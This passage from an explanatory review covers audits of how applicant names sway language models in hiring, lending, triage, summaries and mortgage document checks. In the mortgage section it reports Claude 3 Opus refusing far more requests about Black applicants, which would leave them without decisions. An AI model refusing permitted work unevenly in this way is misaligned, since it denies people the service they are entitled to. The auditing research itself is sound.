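Dividing the earlier result by this factor gives 2.4 / 2.25 ≈ 1.07. The spread was only about 7% larger than chance would produce.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model returns yes at random 10% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time. An auditor who reports how often the six names received different decisions needs to compare that rate with how often six repeated runs disagree, not two.

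The revised analysis uses repeated requests to estimate how far apart six scores for each profile would fall by chance, then divides the observed spread by that estimate. It does this instead of simply dividing by 2.25 because real scores need not follow a bell curve. A ratio above 1 means that scores vary more between names than expected from noise alone. Across 40 combinations of model, domain and condition, 32 ratios were above 1 under the old calculation and 10 under the new one. Most of those 10 came from Llama 3.1 8B, which often repeated its scores so exactly that its noise was close to zero, and dividing by such a small number gives erratic ratios.

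### Testing for a consistent order

The spread can also miss a real effect. If a model takes one point off every application from one group, but its scores for identical requests vary by five points, the spread on each profile will hardly change. Over many profiles, though, that group's average score will be lower than the others'.

Morla and colleagues look for such patterns with a randomisation test. If names make no difference, the six scores for a profile could equally well have gone to the six groups in any other order. The test therefore shuffles each profile's scores among the groups, calculates the gap between the highest and lowest group averages, and repeats this 10,000 times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation for it.

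Shuffling leaves the highest and lowest scores on each profile unchanged, so the test has to use group averages instead of the spread. A significant result means the scores depend on the group, but it does not show which group the model treats differently.

### Four small effects in hiring

The four models were Llama 3.1 8B and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable. Haiku and Llama made decisions in all three domains. The main results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring decisions, made either directly or through a simulated panel.

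Four of the 34 tests, all in hiring, were significant after correction for multiple testing (adjusted p < 0.05). The table shows these four and the two cases in which the spread was clearly above the noise.

| Model | Domain and condition | Spread divided by noise (95% interval) | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | Hiring, direct decision | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hiring, direct decision | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 |
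| Fable | Hiring, simulated panel | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 |
| Sonnet | Hiring, simulated panel | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hiring, step-by-step reasoning | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lending, request for more information | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.000 |

The two statistics disagree in all six cases. In the four significant tests, the groups ranked in a fairly consistent order, but the differences were too small to widen the spread. In the other two cases, Llama's scores varied widely between names without consistently favouring any group.

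White men's names had the lowest average score in all four significant tests. The best- and worst-scoring groups were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on the 100-point scale. The standard deviation of the group differences was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, so resubmitting the same application would usually change an applicant's score more than changing the name would.

Two of Haiku's hiring tests narrowly missed statistical significance. White men's names scored lowest when Haiku could request more information, and Black men's names scored lowest when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step test had the largest gap in the study, 4.54 points between the best- and worst-scoring groups.

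Morla and colleagues wrote half of the hiring profiles later than the rest, which allowed a rough check of the pattern. With the models and conditions pooled, White men's names came last in both halves. The researchers put the probability of this at 0.028 (1/6 × 1/6), which is the chance that a group chosen in advance comes last twice. But they had not predicted which group would come last, so the relevant probability is 1/6, the chance that the same group comes last in both halves.

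One result fell below the four-fifths threshold. When deciding directly, Sonnet advanced candidates with Black women's names 64.6% of the time and those with White men's names 50.0% of the time, a ratio of 77%. Each group had 24 profiles, run twice, so these rates represent 31 and 24 acceptances out of 48. One more acceptance for White men would have raised the ratio to 81%.

### Lending, triage and requests for information

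No lending or triage test was significant, but these tests could easily have missed effects as small as some of those found in hiring. The researchers estimate that, with three runs of each profile, the tests would detect a shift of 0.8 noise standard deviations in one group's scores 92% of the time, but a shift of 0.5 only 48% of the time. A shift of 0.5 in only one of the six groups gives a standard deviation between groups of about 0.2, which is within the range found in hiring.

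Haiku approved 94% of the borderline loans and escalated only 19% of the borderline patients, which also left little room for a name to change its decisions. Llama's lending results are more informative because it approved 56% of the same loans, and they showed no consistent difference between groups.

The information condition tests whether a model requests more evidence about some groups than others. In hiring, Haiku requested more information about 10 of 60 candidates with Black women's names (16.7%), compared with 5 of 60 (8.3%) in each of the groups with the fewest requests. A difference of this size was not unusual under the randomisation test.

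Morla and colleagues also predicted that bias would grow as they moved from a direct decision to reasoning, a panel and a request for information. Bias did not rise steadily in any domain, but they note that their design is too weak to refute the prediction.

### Why the researchers do not generalise

Morla and colleagues say their work offers "an instrument and a correction, not a general finding". Three of the four models come from one company, and the fourth is a much smaller model running on different equipment. The records for some runs list only "Sonnet" or "Fable", without the exact version. With five names per group, the researchers also cannot separate group effects from the effects of particular names.

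The researchers changed one rule after seeing the data, to avoid counting overlapping results twice. Their original rule would have left six significant tests instead of four, and a stricter correction would have left three. They suggest repeating the experiment with 36 profiles and three runs of each, and they consider the low scores for White men the result least likely to replicate. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result, with other names and models, is another reason for caution.

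### Experiments closer to working agents

Some newer experiments use several model calls and suggest that a simulated panel is a poor substitute for a real one. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had teams of five agents triage 120 real emergency cases. The agents answered separately, read some of each other's answers over two rounds and then produced a joint decision. The researchers stated each patient's race instead of signalling it through a name.

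With all five models and all four ways of sharing answers, Black patients received slightly more urgent triage on average than otherwise identical White patients. The largest gap was about 0.07 levels on the five-level scale, which a test with 12 profiles would probably miss. For every model, at least one way of sharing answers left the gap at least as large as in the agents' separate answers. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step did not help, because the earlier agents' triage levels and test orders already differed between Black and White patients.

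Working in a group can also affect which candidates a model asks to investigate. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), simulated hiring committees could ask to investigate a candidate further. A GPT model acting alone asked to investigate more than 87% of both Black and White candidates in the UK. In a committee, the rates fell to 35.7% for Black candidates and 30.5% for White candidates. The résumés signalled identity through country and group details, so this is not purely a name effect. As in AgentFairBench, nobody carried out the investigations.

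A longer process also allows more random variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues built a medical agent that makes five model calls and receives a fixed set of test results partway through. Each decision can affect the next. When they reran identical cases, an action changed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%).

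They also show why counting changed decisions is a poor way to find a small bias. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the agent takes an action for two versions of the same patient. The chance that its two decisions differ is:

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)²

Half of the part in square brackets is the average of the two versions' noise floors. Only the last term comes from the bias. If one version has a 50% chance of the action and the other 60%, the average noise floor is 49% and the decisions differ 50% of the time, so a ten-point bias raises the rate of differing decisions by just one point. An auditor who counts which version gets the better decision, as McNemar's test does, is much more likely to notice the bias.

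None of these experiments gives an agent working tools and changes only the names of the people it handles, and no other published study seems to have done so. *Lumen-bench* (2026) comes fairly close. It lets models call tools in a sandbox with records of 100 invented candidates, but it marks disadvantage by details such as income, disability and neighbourhood. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) tests agents that carry out tasks, but the demographic details describe the agent itself. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) has two agents screen résumés under placeholder names and does not compare groups.

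Such a study would be harder to design than a single-call test. Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed the order of the steps and the result of each medical test so that only the patient's description could cause a difference. Doing the same for an agent that searches the web would remove one of the main ways a name could affect the decision. Researchers would probably need to run the agent both with live search results and with identical ones to separate the search engine's effect from the model's.

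## Name effects in summaries, human review and feedback

A hiring process can have several steps even when no model uses tools. Suppose Jamal Jones applies for a job. One model summarizes his résumé, a second model scores the summary, and a recruiter reads the summary and the score and decides whether to phone him. His name can affect the wording of the summary, the score and the recruiter's judgement.

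When one model summarises each application and a second model scores the summaries, the first may describe Jamal Jones less favourably than Greg Baker even if their résumés are identical. Deleting the name before the scoring step would not undo that. Testing only the scoring step would also miss the difference, because the auditor would give the second model the same summary under both names and compare the scores. To catch it, the auditor has to submit the same résumé under both names at the start of the process and compare the decisions at the end.

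### How a name changes a summary

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested how names affect résumé summaries. The researchers built 1,073 résumés from anonymised job histories and the US Department of Labor's standard lists of job tasks, and paired them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names from a pool of 320 first names, with one name for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B) wrote nearly a million summaries.

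Each summary had four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the résumé, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The prompt required neutral references to the applicant, and 99.6% of the summaries left out the first name. None contained a surname or a gendered pronoun. A reader would therefore rarely see the name, but it could still have influenced the wording.

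The average effects were tiny. Average summary length, counted in words and punctuation marks, ranged from 85 to 119 depending on the model, and the largest difference between groups was 0.71. Average positivity differed by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Larger differences appeared in a minority of cases, mainly in the fourth sentence. The researchers used software to score that sentence for subjectivity and for agency, which is how far it presents the applicant as acting on their own initiative. They also had each model summarise every application twice under the same name, and counted a difference between two names as extreme if it was larger than 95% of the differences between these repeat runs. The three open-weight models produced extreme differences more often between names than between repeat runs, while for GPT-4o-mini the two rates were close.

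In one example, Llama summarised the same application for a chief executive's job under two names. It wrote of "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and listed staff management and fiscal accountability under a Black man's name. The scoring software gave the first sentence an agency score of 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. A recruiter might hardly notice the difference between the sentences, so some of the extreme scores may reflect the software more than the summaries.

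### How the summary affects the next score

To test whether the wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10 based on the original résumé, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary. Gemma wrote the summaries used in this comparison.

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes with the name. Eight names make 28 pairs. If six versions of an application pass and two fail, 12 of the 28 pairs (6 × 2) flip, or 43%. The table uses a passing score of 6.

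| Scoring model | Text it read | Flip rate | Applications with scores at least 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 2.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 10.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 4.4% | 8.3% |

Decisions changed most often when the model read only the evaluative sentence. Including the facts removed most of the extra variation. With the full summary, GPT-4o-mini's decisions were slightly more stable than with the résumé, and Gemma's were slightly less stable. But among the 10% of applications whose evaluative sentences differed most in agency, 15.2% had scores at least two points apart with the full summary, compared with 7.2% with the résumé.

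The evaluative sentence did not consistently help or hurt any group. Average scores differed significantly between groups when the models scored résumés directly, but the differences were negligible when the models scored the evaluative sentence alone. An audit that compared only group averages would miss that individual applicants still passed under one name and failed under another.

It is less clear that the names caused these changes. Two copies of a résumé differ only in the name, but two summaries also differ because of random variation in the first model's writing. That variation alone could explain some or all of the higher flip rates for the evaluative sentence. The researchers' table of flip rates has no matching figure for summaries written twice under the same name. They did find that 72% to 88% of the cases with extreme differences between names also had extreme differences between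 repeat runs, so the models described most of these applications inconsistently even when the name stayed the same.

Nghiem and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the racial group a name suggests, because pairs of names from different groups produced extreme differences more often than pairs from the same group. But the same-group pairs in their study shared a surname, so they also differed less as text. Comparing same-group names that have different surnames would show whether the group itself matters.

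Because name effects overlap with random variation, an employer could have the model summarise each application twice under the applicant's real name, and send the application to a person if the two summaries differ greatly. The researchers estimate that this would catch about three quarters of the cases most sensitive to a change of name, without anyone having to record the applicant's ethnicity.

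### Do human reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

That remedy relies on the person deciding better than the model. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to biased recommendations in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review, so most employers at least claim to have this safeguard.

The researchers recruited participants in the United States through an online platform and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. In each task, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for a job. Two were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four had similarly good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers excluded any decision that selected him. The résumés signalled race through both names and membership of student and heritage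 organisations, so the results do not isolate the effect of names.

Participants first chose candidates without a recommendation, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real embedding models, in which about three quarters of the recommendations favoured White candidates. They also reversed the bias to favour the other group. Because participants had to fill three places from four qualified candidates, they always chose both from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they chose both White candidates.

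| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference when recommendations were absent or balanced. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured each group about as often as the recommendations did. They resisted only when the bias was complete, and then only slightly.

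These percentages can be converted into a callback gap of *p* − ½, where *p* is the share of decisions that include both White candidates, because each White candidate's average chance of selection is (1 + *p*)/2 and each other candidate's is (2 − *p*)/2. For high-status jobs, recommendations that always favoured White candidates gave them a 95% chance of selection, compared with 55% for the others, a gap of 40 points. Without recommendations, the gap was about −1 point.

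The experiment made the recommendations easy to follow because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. A participant who could not choose between them might reasonably have used the recommendation to break the tie. The unqualified candidate never received a recommendation, so the results do not show whether people would overrule a model that preferred someone clearly worse. Professional recruiters might also behave differently, although participants with hiring experience did not make clearly different choices from the others.

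Even so, the results are strong evidence against relying on human review alone to remove bias. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor still followed them in some conditions. Recruiters also have less chance of noticing bias than these participants did, because they don't see the summary the model would have written for the same applicant under another name. The model's written reasons may not help either, since Karvonen and Marks found that those reasons never mentioned the name's effect.

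A reviewer who copies a model's recommendations passes on its bias but does not necessarily increase it. The simulated biases were far larger than most of the name gaps in the hiring audits described earlier, so people who followed a model with a one-point gap would not produce a 40-point gap. Employers might preserve more independent judgement by having reviewers record a decision before they see the recommendation, though Wilson and colleagues did not test this. They gave some participants a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task. Those participants tended to make less stereotyped choices, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

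### When a model scores employees

Names can also influence assessments after hiring. Contact centres use language models to review employees' conversations with customers, checking, for example, whether the employee greeted the customer or acknowledged the problem. These reviews can affect pay and promotion. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The researchers did the work at Observe.AI, a contact-centre software company.

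The test for an effect of ethnicity changed only the employee's name, for example from John to Sathya. The test for religion replaced names such as Daniel with names such as Imran. Other versions also added cues, such as a few Spanish words or a religious expression like "Inshallah".

The average flip rate across the models was 6.02% when only a name signalled ethnicity and 9.71% when the transcript also contained linguistic cues. The name-only figure is the better measure of a name effect, because adding any words to a transcript might change a model's answer, regardless of which group they suggest.

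Neither rate is evidence of bias unless it exceeds the noise floor, which is the share of answers that change when the model receives the same transcript again. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues define the flip rate as the raw share of changed answers and do not subtract the noise floor.

The flip rate counts changes in either direction, so it also does not show who benefits. The contact-centre figures therefore show that the assessments are unstable, but not that employees with Indian or Muslim names receive worse ones.

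Telling the models to be fair made their answers only modestly more consistent. Information about an employee's past performance had a larger effect than names, with flip rates of up to 16.4%. A small name effect could therefore persist across reviews. If a name lowers an employee's score and the next prompt includes that score, the next score could be lower too, even if the model no longer sees the name.

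### Learning preferences from feedback

A model that receives the results of its own decisions can also develop preferences it did not have at the start. Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago demonstrated this with invented groups in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025). The study did not test real names.

Each model played a hiring consultant in a fictional city with four groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it was given a vacancy and one applicant from each group, chose an applicant, and was told whether the hire had succeeded. The only information it had about each applicant was their group. Every hire had a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or job, but the model was not told this.

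If a Tufa succeeded as a doctor, the model tended to choose another Tufa for similar jobs, so it got no evidence that the other groups would have done just as well. *Costly exploration produces stereotypes with dimensions of warmth*, the human study on which the game is based, argues that people form stereotypes in a similar way. Trying an unfamiliar option has a downside, so they stay with what has worked and learn too little about the alternatives.

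Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each group became tied to particular kinds of job. The 20 jobs fell into four types, such as skilled caring jobs like doctor and less skilled ones like childcare aide. For each group, the researchers calculated the entropy of its hires, which measures how widely they were spread:

*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log₂ *pⱼ*

Here *pⱼ* is the share of the group's hires in job type *j*. Entropy is 2 when the hires are spread evenly over the four types and 0 when they are all in one type. The stratification index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, so a higher index means more segregation.

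Random choices gave an index of 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. Human players scored 0.84, and the most advanced models from each developer in the study averaged 1.39. These scores have the same entropy as spreading each group's hires evenly over about 3.4 job types for random choice, 2.2 for people and 1.5 for the models. OpenAI's o3 had the highest index, at 1.83.

The jobs each group ended up in changed each time the researchers restarted the game, which suggests that the models learned most of these preferences during play. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than their predecessors, even though they generally scored better on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A test made up of isolated questions cannot detect a preference that forms only after several rounds of feedback.

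Every applicant in the game had a 90% success rate, so the models could stay with a familiar group without reducing their expected successes. The models also had only a group label to distinguish the applicants. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70, and most models then chose almost at random. Real résumés contain much more information, so the effect in hiring could be considerably weaker.

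A bonus for choosing a variety of groups for each type of job worked better than asking the models to be fair, and brought nearly all of them below the random level. An employer could not simply use the same bonus with real ethnic groups, because it rewards the model for taking a person's group into account.

The result does not apply to a screening tool that handles every application separately and keeps no record of earlier hires. If an employer gives a model the names and performance of past recruits, a test done before the tool goes into use could miss preferences that form later. The employer would need to repeat the matched-pair test with that history in the prompt.

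## Names in mortgage decisions

Mortgage lenders decide both whether to lend and what interest rate to charge, so a name can cost a borrower money even when the application succeeds. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) measured both outcomes in models from 2023 and early 2024. The models generally treated Black applicants worse when the prompt stated their race, but the gap was much smaller in the one model tested with names. Later experiments with names have found no clear gap in approvals. However, names still strongly affect newer models' answers in a different mortgage task, picking out bank deposits that might come from abroad.

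### Real applications with race added

Bowen and colleagues used 1,000 applications from 2022, taken from the records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers made three versions of each application, with invented scores of 640, 715 and 790. Each version appeared once with the line "Race: Black" and once with "Race: White", which made 6,000 requests per model. The prompt also listed the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps.

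The researchers treat mortgage underwriting as a test case for the many financial tasks in which a model has access to customers' details. They do not expect lenders to hand underwriting to an off-the-shelf model.

In the table, positive gaps favour White applicants.

| Model | Approved, White | Approved, Black | Approval gap (points) | Extra interest for Black applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
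| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 31.9 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | −0.3 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 8.3 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96% | 87% | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 97% | 96% | 1.1 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 84% | 74% | 9.8 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 99% | 99% | 0.3 | 0.24 |

All eight models are now old. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented the same results at a conference in January 2026 without adding newer models.

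GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers used for most of their experiments, denied Black applicants about three times as often as White applicants. GPT-4 approved both groups at equal rates but charged Black applicants more interest, so an audit of approvals alone would have missed the disparity. The interest gap was statistically significant in all eight models.

Given up to ten attempts, Claude 3 Opus answered 99.6% of requests about White applicants and 74.3% of those about Black applicants. When it did not answer, it often explained that lending decisions should not depend on race. In an automated process, such refusals, though they may look like a safeguard, would leave Black applicants without a decision far more often than White applicants.

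When the researchers repeated the main experiment on GPT-4 Turbo three months later, the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.44.

### Names and cities instead of stated race

Lenders would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, but the model might well see their name. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the race line with names that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey perceived as Black or as White. They ran this experiment only on GPT-4 Turbo.

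Applicants with Black-coded names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often, and their interest rates were 0.10 points higher. These gaps are 15% and 29% as large as those for stated race. A Black-coded name raised interest rates about as much as a credit score 8 points lower, compared with about 30 points for stated race.

A name is a weaker signal of race than an explicit label, which probably explains part of the difference. The label may also have suggested to the model that race was relevant to the decision. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

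In another version, the prompt named the applicant's city, either the one with the highest share of Black residents in the state or the one with the lowest. Interest rates were 0.06 points higher in the cities with the highest share, and approval rates did not clearly differ. Cities are a poor signal in some states, including twelve where the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than 5 percentage points.

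### Larger gaps for riskier loans

The gaps were larger for applicants with weaker finances. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap was 13.3 points with race stated and 2.5 points with names. Its interest gap was 0.47 points with race stated and 0.15 points with names. Gaps for stated race also widened when applicants had large debts relative to their income or wanted to borrow a large share of the property's value.

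This pattern in approvals may arise because GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all strong applicants, which left little room for race to matter. When Bowen and colleagues analysed the odds of approval instead of percentage points, most of the differences between safer and riskier loans were too small to distinguish from chance. The interest gap is better evidence that the model penalised risky Black applicants more, because a model can raise the rate even on a loan it approves.

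To test whether the higher rates reflected a real difference in risk, the researchers checked 1,000 actual loans and found no significant difference between Black and White borrowers in how often they fell behind on payments. Given the borrowers' true race, GPT-4 Turbo still set rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for White borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan-to-value ratios. The comparison of late payments was imprecise, however. After adjustment for the same factors, the late-payment rate was 2.5 percentage points lower for Black borrowers, with a margin of error of more than 8 points, so there could still be a substantial difference in either direction.

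### What the interest gap costs

The monthly payment on a fixed-rate loan of *P* dollars is:

payment = *P* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

Here *r* is the monthly interest rate and *n* is the number of payments. Bowen and colleagues give the example of a $334,000 loan over 30 years, or 360 payments, to a borrower with a credit score of 654. With race stated, they estimate a rate of 5.41% for a White borrower and 5.88% for a Black borrower. Dividing each by 12 gives monthly rates of 0.45083% and 0.49%:

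White borrower: 334,000 × 0.0045083 / (1 − 1.0045083⁻³⁶⁰) ≈ $1,877.60

Black borrower: 334,000 × 0.0049 / (1 − 1.0049⁻³⁶⁰) ≈ $1,976.80

The difference is $99.20 a month. Over 360 months, it comes to about $35,700.

The gap for names is smaller. If a borrower with a White-coded name also pays 5.41%, a borrower with a Black-coded name would pay 0.15 percentage points more, or 5.56%. The monthly payment would rise by $31.41 to $1,909.01, which adds about $11,300 over the full term. Someone who sells the house or refinances early would pay less extra.

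These are averages, and few borrowers would lose exactly that amount. GPT-4 Turbo could choose rates only in half-point steps, so an average gap of 0.15 points could mean that three borrowers in ten paid half a point more and the rest paid nothing extra.

### Two instructions with different side effects

Bowen and colleagues tried adding two instructions to GPT-4 Turbo's prompt. One, placed before each of the two questions, was to "use no bias". The other was to comply with fair lending law. The last two columns show how each instruction changed the average interest rate for each group.

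| Instruction | Approval gap (points) | Interest gap (points) | Change in White rate | Change in Black rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 0.35 | – | – |
| Use no bias | −0.1 | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| Comply with fair lending law | 2.4 | 0.25 | +0.18 | +0.08 |

The plain instruction closed the approval gap and removed about 60% of the interest gap. The legal instruction narrowed both gaps but made loans more expensive for everyone, which a lender would miss by looking only at the gaps.

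Both tests stated the applicant's race, so they do not show whether either instruction would remove the smaller effect of names. In hiring, the effect of an instruction varied greatly with the model and the rest of the prompt, so neither instruction can be assumed to remove it.

### Later tests of approvals

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3 12B 1,500 matched pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in a Black-coded or White-coded name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-coded names and 27.13% of those with Black-coded names. It approved only the White-coded name in 12 pairs and only the Black-coded name in 10. The gap and its approximate 95% margin of error are:

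(12 − 10) / 1,500 ± 1.96 × √22 / 1,500 ≈ 0.13 ± 0.61 percentage points

The upper limit on the gap is about 0.75 points, which rules out the 1.3-point gap found in GPT-4 Turbo. Tripathy and Buckmann also found no gap in Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3.1-8B. These are all fairly small open-weight models, but Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant name effect on consumer credit decisions in five newer and mostly larger ones.

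Neither study had the models give an interest rate, where GPT-4 Turbo's bias was clearest. Morla and colleagues asked for a rate tier, but their lending tests could easily have missed small differences. The prompts were also short, and a longer one from a lender could produce a gap, as the company profile did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

### Flagging deposits as foreign

Lenders also use models to check an applicant's documents before anyone decides on the loan. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 47 questions like those loan officers ask about bank statements and application forms. The researchers wrote the bank statements using statistics from 300 real ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 81%, and the most common error was picking out too many transactions.

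One question was "Which list of deposits, if any, could be of foreign origin?" The mortgage software company Tidalwave (2026) lists the question among examples from past use of its assistant, so it reflects a real task. Tidalwave helped fund the study and employs four of its nine authors. The company has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models need specialised software around them.

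To test for bias, Toles and colleagues added deposits described only as "ACH CREDIT" followed by the sender's name. ACH is the network US banks use for most electronic transfers, including some international ones. The researchers combined common first names and surnames into ten full names for each of six languages. They wrote the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names both in their own scripts and in Latin letters.

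The table shows how often each model flagged the deposit. The gap is the average rate for the five other languages, in their usual scripts, minus the rate for English.

| Model | English | Spanish and French | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, own script | The same names in Latin letters | Gap (points) | Gap with CRIT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 58 | 58 |
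| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 35% | 100% | 57% | 74 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 100% | 23% | 66 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 42 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 75% | 100% | 83% | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 77% | 50% | 42 | 18 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 65% | 100% | 57% | 56 | 22 |

On average, the models flagged 15.7% of deposits from senders with English names and 74.0% of the others, a gap of 58.3 points. With only ten names per language, one name moves a model's rate for that language by 10 points, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall gap is far too large to be due to a few names.

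The last column shows the results for CRIT, the researchers' own agent. It has the model list every deposit that might be relevant, state its assumptions and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The software then keeps only the deposits rated 5, which are supposed to require no assumptions. This reduced the average gap to 33.1 points.

Both averages depend heavily on the script. US bank statements normally print names in Latin letters, so the most realistic comparison leaves out the Arabic, Hindi and Chinese scripts. Without them, the gap recalculated from the published rates is 34.6 points for the ordinary models and 2.0 points with CRIT. GPT-5.5 never flagged a personal name in Latin letters, even without CRIT.

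CRIT worked less well on company names, where the average gap fell from 64.9 to 49.4 points but widened for Claude and Kimi. Being stricter also led GPT-5.5 to miss at least one transaction on 7.7% of all the questions that asked for a list of transactions, up from 1.3%.

### How a flag could affect a borrower

The researchers varied the names of the people who sent the money, but not the name of the applicant, who would bear any harm. That harm would still fall mainly on particular ethnic groups, because applicants with relatives called García or Hussein are more likely to receive money from people with those names.

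Suppose an applicant's mother contributes $10,000 to the deposit on a house. If the assistant flags her transfer as possibly foreign, the loan officer might ask for her bank statements and a letter explaining the gift. Finding these documents could delay the application long enough for the applicant to lose the house to another buyer or for the lender's interest rate guarantee to expire.

This sequence is an inference. The Close's *New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders* points out that the experiment did not measure loan denials or pricing. It also did not track what loan officers do with a flag. Loan officers may dismiss most flags, especially if they know that the assistant flags too much. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab that supported the research, describes the bias as having "direct fair lending implications". That is plausible but depends on those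 later steps.

### When a name is real evidence

The question invited a guess, and the description gave the models little to go on besides the name. A deposit from someone with a Chinese name may in fact be more likely to come from abroad than one from someone with an English name, so it is debatable whether using the name was biased.

Many people with Spanish or Chinese names bank in the United States, and many people called Smith bank in London or Toronto, so a name may be a weak clue to where a deposit comes from. Suppose 3% of deposits from people with English names come from abroad, compared with 9% of deposits from people with other names. A model that flagged every non-English name and no English one would be using a real threefold difference. But in 1,000 deposits from each group, it would wrongly flag 910 domestic deposits and miss 30 foreign ones.

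Under US law, a lender cannot justify treating applicants differently by race merely by showing that race improves its predictions. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of loan pricing, found that an underwriting model could reduce a gap between groups by using race and gender, but that this would be unlawful disparate treatment.

Relying on the name is unequal treatment when the records of two deposits differ only in the sender's name and only the deposit with the foreign-sounding name brings the applicant extra work or delay. This is true even if the loan officer asked about foreign origin rather than ethnicity. There is no unequal treatment if the lender requests the same documents for every deposit above a certain size, or if nobody acts on the flag. A lender can also use a name to identify a particular sender without guessing their background, for example to check whether a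 payment came from the employer listed on the application.

A payment record may show the sending bank, the original currency or a code for international transfers, which would often settle whether a deposit came from abroad. A loan officer could ask the assistant to list only deposits with one of these details. For the deposits in the experiment, which had none, the assistant could treat the names alike by answering either that nothing indicates a foreign origin or that any of the deposits could be foreign.

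Toles and colleagues ran a stricter test of bias on payment services, using six questions to which foreign origin is irrelevant. On average, the models picked out deposits made through mainly non-US services, such as Alipay, only 2.8 points more often than those made through US ones, such as PayPal. Gemini picked out deposits made through informal transfer networks such as *hawala*, which many migrant workers use, 23.2 points more often than those made through the formal non-US services, while Claude picked them out 7.1 points less often. The researchers did not test personal names with these questions, so it is unknown whether a sender's name would also make a model more likely to suspect, for instance, an undisclosed loan.

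## Names that signal religion, caste or migrant origin

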